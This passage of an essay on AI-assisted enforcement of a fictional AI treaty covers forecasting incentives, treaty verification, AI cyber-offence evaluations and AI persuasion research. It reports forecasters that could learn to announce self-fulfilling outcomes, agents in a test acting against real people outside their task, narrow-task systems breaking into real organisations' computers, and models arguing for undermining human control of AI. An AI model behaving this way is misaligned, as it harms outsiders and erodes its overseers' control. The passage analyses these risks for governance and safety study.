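Even without a planner, publishing a forecast can change events, as with the two forecasts of Belmar's cheating that would each have proved accurate. Sometimes only one forecast can be accurate. Suppose that Belmar has a 10% chance of cheating if the published forecast is zero, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 10% would then make the real chance 15%. The only accurate forecast is 20%, because publishing it makes the real chance 20%.

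The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast always exists if people's reactions change smoothly with it. But governments often act only when a forecast crosses a threshold, and then an accurate public forecast may not exist. Suppose Ardia sends extra inspectors whenever the published chance that Belmar will cheat is 50% or more. The actual chance is 10% with the extra inspectors and 70% without them. Any forecast of 50% or more is therefore too high, because Ardia sends the inspectors, and any forecast below 50% is too low, because it doesn't.

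When more than one forecast would prove accurate once published, the usual scoring can favour the one with the worst outcome. Suppose that forecasts of a 30% and a 95% chance of cheating would both prove accurate. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and about 0.05, and lower scores are better. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to announce 95%, because near-certain cheating is easier to predict than occasional cheating.

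Training on past events avoids this incentive because forecasts can't affect outcomes that have already happened. OpenForecaster and AlphaBet both learned this way. A system that kept learning from its live forecasts would lose this protection unless its developers adopted Scientist AI's ban on such rewards. The ban would remove the incentive, but published forecasts would still affect events.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed asking instead what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Developers could train such a system only on forecasts that a machine had randomly hidden from everyone, so that influencing readers could never earn a reward. A cabinet that wants a warning often wants this kind of forecast. "Belmar has a 70% chance of cheating if nobody reacts" is a good reason to send inspectors, and it remains true after they are sent, but it doesn't cover whether sending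 them will work.

A forecaster can answer that too by giving a separate probability for each response, here 70% without extra inspectors and 10% with them. Both numbers stay accurate after publication, even though no single forecast could. A planner needs only a table of moves and their probabilities, and these numbers are its first two rows.

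## Monitoring agreements: inspecting with consent and looking without it

A forecast that Belmar will probably cheat gives Ardia a reason to look, which it can do in three ways. Its inspectors can check the chips, records and sites that Belmar opens to them. Its analysts can search satellite images and public documents for data centres that Belmar never declared. Its intelligence service can break into Belmar's computers, to read what is there or to stop a forbidden training run. Carlsmith lists both privacy-preserving inspection and offensive cyber techniques for shutting down dangerous projects among the ways AI could help restrain AI development, but the two require very different abilities.

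### What inspectors can check with little or no AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of verification into four checks:

- The declared computing took place as declared.
- It followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

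Much of this needs no AI. To check a declared training run, inspectors can rerun parts of it on computers they trust and compare the results. If Belmar falsifies 5% of a very long record and inspectors rerun 60 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. Detecting code and data built specially to survive such reruns is still an unsolved problem.

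Power meters let inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for what the chips did, but the margin of error matters. Suppose Belmar declares a site with 20,000 chips, and 5% of their work remains unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the hidden work could reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft treaty starts to require approval, in about seven hours. It could reach the 10^24 limit in 29 days. The treaty between Ardia and Belmar is much stricter than the rules Baker and colleagues had in mind, which covered thousands of chips running for months. They consider sensors outside the chips best suited to agreements that can tolerate significant error.

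The table gives a rough judgement of how much AI each check needs, based on their descriptions.

| Check | What inspectors compare | Need for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Chip identities, camera footage and custody records with the declared stock | None |
| Partial rerun | Recomputed segments with the declared results | None |
| Power accounting | Measured power with what the declared work should use | Little |
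| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff accounts with the declaration | None |
| Review of code and data | The declared training code and data with the rules | Considerable |

Better access can also replace technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection of data centres can often stand in for technical methods that do not exist yet. However, Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms from two-party arms control agreements, the parties inspected each other. If Ardia and Belmar follow that pattern, Ardians will inspect Belmar's military data centres, which is why Belmar wants an exemption.

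### An inspector whose memory can be erased

Baker and colleagues compare three ways to examine code and data that a state will not show its rival. Fixed software can run tests that both sides agreed on, but its developers have to foresee every way of cheating. Human auditors can follow up on anything odd, but they remember what they saw. An AI auditor could also follow up, and its operator could then erase its memory.

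*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the kind of protected computing that this requires. Applied to the treaty, it would work roughly like this:

1. Ardia and Belmar agree on an inspector program, and each examines its code.
2. The program runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The enclave signs a digital fingerprint of all the software inside it.
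3. Each government compares the fingerprint with the version it approved. Belmar releases its encrypted records only if they match.
4. The AI inspector reads the training code, logs and data, and designs further tests if something looks wrong.
5. The enclave sends out a signed verdict, and the operator erases everything else.

The narrow output protects Belmar's largest secrets very well. One yes-or-no answer a week gives away at most 52 bits a year, while a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits. Small secrets are less well protected, because forty answers are enough to identify any square on Earth about 20 metres across. A rigged inspection program could still give away the position of a missile base, so both sides have to examine the program beforehand.

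The inspector needs to understand code, know how developers train AI, and notice when an ordinary-looking job is something else. Of the listed dangerous capabilities, these skills come closest to AI development and the flaw-finding part of cyber-offence. The inspector doesn't need to persuade anyone or access any computer outside the enclave.

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this. Capability now looks like the smaller worry, since by June 2026 Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws in software. Reliability still matters a lot, because an inspector that raised 49 false alarms and one real one each year would give Belmar an excuse to dismiss the real one.

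The larger problem is the security of the enclave. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack existing versions, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has piloted confidential safety tests with some of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an earlier assessment that inspectors could not yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data, and adds that the technology is getting closer to allowing this. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* relies less on the inspected party's own chips. The two sides would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both have checked for the confidential analysis.

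Progress in hacking threatens all of these designs. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Claude models have found a new way to attack mathematical problems that underlie secure encryption, though Anthropic says this poses no immediate threat. An enclave's security depends on its encryption and its hardware. Baker and colleagues therefore want expert attackers, perhaps including intelligence agencies, to try to break the verification equipment before anyone relies on it. So even inspection by consent needs some offensive skill, though it is used in testing and with the owner's permission.

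### Searching for what nobody declared

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. To find others, an AI system would collect satellite images, including infrared ones that show heat, along with news reports, social media posts and suppliers' documents. It would pick out buildings that might hold many chips, compare them with the list of declared sites, and rank the undeclared ones for human analysts. This takes image recognition and extensive reading in several languages.

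Finding hidden data centres also takes several independent sources, because they are rare. Suppose Belmar has 10,000 large industrial buildings and two of them conceal data centres. Software that recognises 90% of data centres and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings would flag about 102, of which one or two would be real. If analysts then check the flagged buildings against electricity use, keeping 90% of the real sites and 5% of the others, about seven remain. Inspectors could visit seven buildings in a week or two. A more capable model would help, though less than a second set of records does.

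Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and public information only as supplements, because a determined state could build underground or under water, or spread its training over many small sites. These methods have drawbacks for the state. For example, few companies have built a data centre under water, and hiring one gives more people the chance to report the project.

AI may weaken that protection. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each person in a forbidden project of that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If the project had only 20 people and AI did the rest of the engineering, the chance would be 18%. Baker and colleagues suggest that some human staff would remain, such as the people who build and maintain data centres, and that rules might require AI systems doing engineering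 work to refuse to help with violations and to report them.

The search needs no hacking. Its main danger is that software that can find a concealed data centre can probably also help to find a concealed radar station, or a printing press that a government wants to close. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that unrestrained verification could centralise information and power. Limiting who sees the results and what the software looks for would reduce this danger. Making the model less capable would do little, because the search is not very demanding.

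### Breaking in

National intelligence is the only one of the six sources that may work without the other side's cooperation, and it can include hacking. An AI system hacking for Ardia would have to break into a defended network, reach the right machines unnoticed, recognise signs of a forbidden training run, and bring back the evidence. To disrupt the run, it would also have to alter or disable something.

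Military data centres would be among the hardest targets, so the system would need an ability close to the one OpenAI labels "Critical". A model reaches that threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this threshold.

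Even a successful break-in might damage the treaty. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence evidence harder to verify, and Belmar would have trouble telling a spy in its network from a saboteur. Ardia also cannot be sure that an AI agent would only look. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes an AISI test in which agents acted against real people outside their task.

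### Where the skill comes from

If hacking ability has to be trained deliberately, developers could build a model that is excellent at reading code for inspections without teaching it to hack. But if that ability comes with general programming skill, any model good enough at inspecting code would also be good at hacking.

Anthropic supports the second view. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack. They say the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

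*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disputes this. It suggests that most of the gain probably came from reinforcement learning on cyberattacks during post-training, since such tasks are nearly ideal for this kind of training because a computer can easily check whether an attack has worked. This is a reasonable guess from outside the company, but Anthropic's staff know what they trained on, and their explicit denial deserves more weight.

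The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. General programming training material can contain security exercises that nobody included to teach hacking. This was the case for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot removed the exercises. Most of the skill probably comes from general ability, and practice on security problems adds to it.

### Five months to build, five hours to solve

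AISI's tests show how fast the skill has grown. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

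AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the test, according to Geo News, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The British government had not expected any model to solve it until 2027.

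Zero Energy also had no human defenders, and AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before. Real products are harder to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Belmar's military data centres may still be beyond a model like this, though given the progress of the past eight months it would be unwise to rely on that for long.

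### Where repair and attack part

A defender and an attacker both start by examining a program, noticing something suspicious and confirming that it is a real flaw. After that, their work differs.

| Stage | To fix the flaw | To use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the program | Same | Same |
| Confirm the flaw is real | Same | Same |
| Next step | Write and test a repair | Turn the flaw into a reliable way to control the program |
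| Afterwards | Get users to install the repair | Combine it with other flaws and pursue a goal inside the system |

Anthropic's models show that AI can be good at the shared part and bad at the attacker's part. In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at identifying and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned by the ability to turn flaws into exploits and to combine the pieces into a complete attack. That was one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally.

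Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from about fifteen benchmarks. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend in developing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws was much less clear because earlier models were already good at it. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one.

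The separation is not complete. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build an exploit to check that a flaw is real. Defenders also want to know which flaws an attacker could combine, so they can repair those first. For the treaty, though, a less capable inspector may be enough. An AI at about the level of Opus 4.6 could look for disguised code in Belmar's records, and its owners would have much less to fear if someone stole it. At Anthropic, only about two months separated that model from Mythos Preview, but Ardia and Belmar can keep using an older model.

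### Reserving the strongest models for defenders

Developers have responded by giving defenders the strongest models first. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits so that they could repair important software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more in April and 262% more in May than the 2025 level. The credits may explain some of the rise, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search.

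Anthropic has since widened access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it announced that the successor model would be available through its Claude Security product. It also announced a $35 million fund for open-source software and plans to expand a programme that verifies cyber users.

OpenAI relies partly on refusals. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick the model, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. A persistent user could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also tries to recognise repeated attempts across conversations.

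These measures only temporarily limit who can use the best models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months. If that gap holds, anyone could download the equivalent of April's Mythos Preview between August and November. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reports more AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributes the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and says none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

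Defenders have to use the extra months well, and they have started to. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a repair protects only those who install it, and a senior official at the same agency argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

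Restricted access is even less effective at preventing misuse by governments. Ardia's intelligence service could qualify for access as a defender, since it protects Ardia's networks, and then use the same model against Belmar's. If Ardia's companies decide who gets the best models, Belmar also has a good reason not to trust an inspector built on one of those models.

### How much of monitoring needs a hacker

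The objection fully applies to breaking in, because breaking in is itself the dangerous capability. Any system that could enter Belmar's military network would be dangerous in other hands.

The concern about dangerous capabilities applies only partly to inspection by consent. Counting chips, rerunning computations and reading power meters need no dangerous capability. An AI that is very good at reading code could probably also hack, but a weaker one can do much of the work, and the AI has no network to attack inside the enclave. Monitoring without consent by searching public data needs no hacking, and the danger is that governments would use the results for other purposes.

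Whether the treaty can do without break-ins depends on hidden sites. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat takes the route least likely to be detected, so the weakest check roughly sets the strength of the whole system. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 25% of hidden data centres. Belmar would build a hidden one, and a better AI inspector at the declared sites would make no difference. Suppose also that satellite searches and chip records raise the detection rate for hidden data centres to 45%, and that break-ins raise it further to 65%.

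With Drexler's values for an arms race, Ardia needs a chance of detection just above 5%, which it can reach without breaking into anything. If cooperation is worth 50 to each side instead of 95, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%, which only a hacker could achieve in this example.

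## Risk communication: informing people and persuading them

Inspections begin only if both countries ratify the treaty, and Belmar's parliament is divided. An AI communicator needs different abilities depending on whether its job is to inform legislators and voters or to persuade them.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing people means giving them accurate and relevant information, including information that counts against the speaker's own view. It succeeds if their beliefs become more accurate, whatever they then decide. Persuasion tries to bring people to a conclusion chosen in advance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives a textbook account of persuasion as intentional, conducted through language or other symbols, and free of coercion. Manipulation also aims at a chosen conclusion, but it bypasses people's judgement, for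 example with false claims or a hidden purpose.

Suppose a Belmar legislator asks whether the treaty would close her university's AI laboratory, which has 12 high-end chips. An informing system answers that the laboratory can stay open, because the limit outside monitored sites is 16 chips, but that it could buy only four more. A persuading system says that the laboratory can stay open and moves on to the dangers of an arms race. A manipulating system falsely adds that nearly all her colleagues have decided to vote yes.

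A speaker can manipulate people using only true statements, which researchers call paltering. For example, "Ardian inspectors will enter our military sites" and "Ardia has spied on those sites for years" could both be true, and together they suggest that the inspections are a cover for spying.

Officials mostly need information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. It found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Belmar's legislators probably know less. A ratification campaign also needs some persuasion, because the treaty's opponents will campaign too. The campaign never needs manipulation, which would give those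 opponents their best argument if discovered.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 AI models, and rated the statement again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. The effect of a conversation is how many points it moved people towards the model's position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

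| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, frontier models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

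To pick the replies, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

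The paper's 2025 preprint reports that this method raised the persuasiveness of a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Based on the researchers' figures, training with fifty times as much computation would produce about the same gain. However, a version of GPT-4o chose the small model's words, and the experiments do not show whether a small model could do this too.

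Ordinary post-training also mattered. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training computation.

Personal information helped very little. Some models were given the participant's age, party, initial opinion and reasons for holding it, but this never increased persuasion by more than one point. Persuasion therefore doesn't seem to require a detailed model of each person, although the version of GPT-4o that picked the replies had in effect learned a rough model of people in general.

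Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies. Appealing to the participant's moral values and listening at length before arguing both did worse than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

### Bigger models and more capable ones

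Model size matters even less when people read a single message. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), some of the same researchers had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. That advantage was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, and the best models' messages already always were. Larger models keep a modest advantage in conversation, which is also more persuasive than a single message. Talking to GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

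In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven frontier models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The models argued about the minimum wage and about college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, a conversation with a model raised support for lower fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. The comparison somewhat favours the models, since the videos lasted a minute at most and a typical conversation had seven rounds.

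Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok 4 was the least. But Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a demanding test of expert knowledge, so persuasiveness does not closely track academic ability. Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' success to recent gains in general capability, but their experiments cannot test this directly because they included no older models.

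They also found that instructions to use facts do not help every model. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17 points to 20 but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. GPT-5 did best when it was free to choose its own approach, and it then often urged people to act, for example by signing a petition. Ardia's communicators would have to test whether the instruction makes each model more persuasive.

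### Against debating champions

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then ran a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human debaters chose the issues, were paid for their research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

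| Human persuaders | Effect of a conversation (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but the AI still led by 4.1.

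The AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage therefore came mostly from the amount of information it could supply rather than from deeper insight into people. Ardia could make its communicator less overpowering by limiting how much and how fast it writes.

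In a separate test, canvassers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. All the conversations were in text between strangers, so the results may not apply to a legislator talking to a colleague she has trusted for years.

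### What persuasion does to accuracy

Persuasive chatbots made more false claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had an AI system check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Picking the most persuasive replies also lowered accuracy, by 2.2 percentage points in the open models.

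The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, post-training and personal information that the researchers identified had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. With these combinations, the chatbots made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models which keep adding claims eventually run out of reliable facts, not that false claims persuade better than true ones. Consistent with this, when the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive.

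But true claims do not clearly persuade better than false ones either. In the contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of false claims also hardly affected whether people thought their partner had lied. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI persuaders succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood, but its planned analysis of participants' final trials found only limited evidence of a difference. A Belmar voter cannot be expected to catch the errors, so the system's builders have to prevent them.

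### Whether an honest system still persuades

In 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and two colleagues showed that conversations with an AI could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could also increase belief. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either against it or for it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

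| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. When instructed to be accurate, it kept about 85% of its ability to correct them but just over a third of its ability to spread them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

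Correcting the false claims also worked. After the first experiment, the AI rebutted them in another conversation, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, these corrections came immediately, and Ardia could not count on correcting claims that quickly during a campaign.

Being accurate probably makes an honest persuader only slightly less persuasive in political arguments too. In the most persuasive combinations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, about 7 of the 22.5 claims per conversation were inaccurate. If each claim adds 0.3 points, removing the inaccurate ones would reduce the effect by about 2 points to nearly 14, still far above the average of 9.4. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all claims count equally. Imitation training provides some direct evidence, since it raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making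 the models less persuasive. But no experiment discussed here trained a persuader specifically to be accurate, and the instruction to GPT-4o is only a substitute for such training.

The larger difficulty is that limiting a model to accurate claims favours the truth only when the evidence is lopsided. Costello and colleagues rated 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories false, so a model limited to accurate claims could offer little support for them. Whether Belmar should ratify the treaty is not a question with a true or false answer, and a chatbot limited to true statements could argue for either side at length. It could also use true statements to mislead people. Across the first three experiments, AI systems that promoted conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

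Ardia and Belmar could instead reward the system for informing people. Legislators could answer factual questions with known answers before and after using it, such as whether the treaty would have banned the training run of DeepSeek-R1 (Scher and colleagues estimate that it would have). The system would score well if more legislators answered correctly afterward, regardless of how they later voted. Opponents of the treaty could write half of the questions, which would make it harder for the system to score well by leaving out their best facts.

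### Communicating AI risk itself

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested risk communication on the treaty's subject, though with a human speaker. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control if companies continued largely unimpeded.

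The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

The evidence is weak, because the audience chose to attend, there was no control group, and the speaker helped write the paper. It also doesn't show whether the event informed people or persuaded them, since nobody knows the correct probability. Before the event, people who knew more and people who knew less gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more, and newcomers' confidence had risen the most. If the event had mainly passed on what experts know, the newcomers'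 views should have moved towards the experts' rather than away from them. But the group of experts was tiny, and they may have been wrong.

### Models that will argue for anything

An AI system's skill at persuasion matters less if it refuses to argue for harmful ends. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade, using 600 statements that included conspiracy theories, calls to undermine human control of AI, and incitement to serious crimes. They told models to persuade a simulated person of each statement, and another model judged whether each one tried. Many models that refused direct requests for help with a crime would try to persuade someone else to commit it.

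By February 2026, developers had made uneven progress. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful statements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for its predecessor. When set to reason at length, it complied with about 25%.

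Even the two more cautious models refused only 15 to 20% of the time when the topic was a conspiracy theory or undermining human control. Belmar's treaty opponents could therefore probably use a commercial model to argue for removing limits on AI. More encouragingly, Costello and colleagues found that when they told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

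These differences probably come from training, like those in the negotiating agents' use of threats, and they give developers political influence. If both campaigns in Belmar use the same company's model, that company can affect the vote by deciding which side the model will argue for.

### Narrow does not mean safe

A small model can explain a treaty. With the right post-training and a good judge of its replies, it can also argue for one about as well as a frontier model from 2024. It does not need to be good at hacking or planning to do either. The objection's third premise, that useful abilities come only with high general capability, therefore fails for risk communication.

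But the same results mean that persuasive models are hard to control. Anyone can download a small open model and remove its safeguards. If Belmar's intelligence service wanted a program to spread false rumours in Ardia, it would not need a frontier model either. Limiting general capability would not stop it, because the dangerous ability here is persuasion.

How much harm a persuasive chatbot could do depends heavily on how many people it reaches and when. Suppose 48% of Belmar's voters support the treaty just before a referendum, and a foreign campaign uses a chatbot to try to win over the treaty's opponents. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the four models increased the share of people on the chatbot's side by 12 to 19 percentage points. With a 15-point effect, the campaign would need full conversations with about 13% of the electorate to reach 50% support. If the conversations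 took place ten months earlier and their effects faded as they did in the contest with human experts, it would need about 90%, more voters than the opposition has.

A single conversation therefore probably falls well short of the severe harm in Google's threshold for manipulation. An assistant that legislators consult every day could come closer to it, because it already has their attention and can raise the subject again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

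## Does a limited assignment keep a capable system limited?

The objection's fourth premise is that a bounded task does not reliably prevent harm from a system with dangerous abilities. Many people are reassured when a system's task is limited, as with a chatbot that explains the treaty only when a legislator asks it a question. But in 2026, several AI systems with narrow jobs broke into the computers of real organisations, which is direct evidence for the premise.

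### Systems that only answer

Harm requires aim and access as well as ability, and a tool has very little access because it only returns an output for a person to use. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like this. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) quotes his case at length before arguing against it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. The software has no reason to trick the driver because it is not trying to maximise anything.

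In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both work out which action would best serve some aim. The tool then summarises the answer for a person, while the agent carries out the action. For Ardia, a tool would list ten packages of terms and stop, so it could influence Belmar only through the officials who read the list. Anthropic reasons similarly about Claude Mythos 5, and considers misuse much less likely when customers receive only a specific output, such as a repair for a software flaw, than when they can steer the model directly.

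This argument is strong when applied to a program that compares chip records, but weaker for one that recommends plans, because people carry out the plans. Adding a simple rule that picks the best forecast turns a forecaster into a planner, and people can also misuse honest answers. Gwern adds that the more users trust a tool, the less they check its answers.

An older essay, *Tools want to become agents*, points out that the best plan an AI tool can suggest may be to let it act as an agent. If Ardia asks for the best way to reach a deal by March with the resources it has, those resources include the AI system itself, so the correct answer may be to let the system talk to Belmar directly. Ardia's officials can refuse, but they would knowingly be choosing a worse plan.

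### Why people prefer agents

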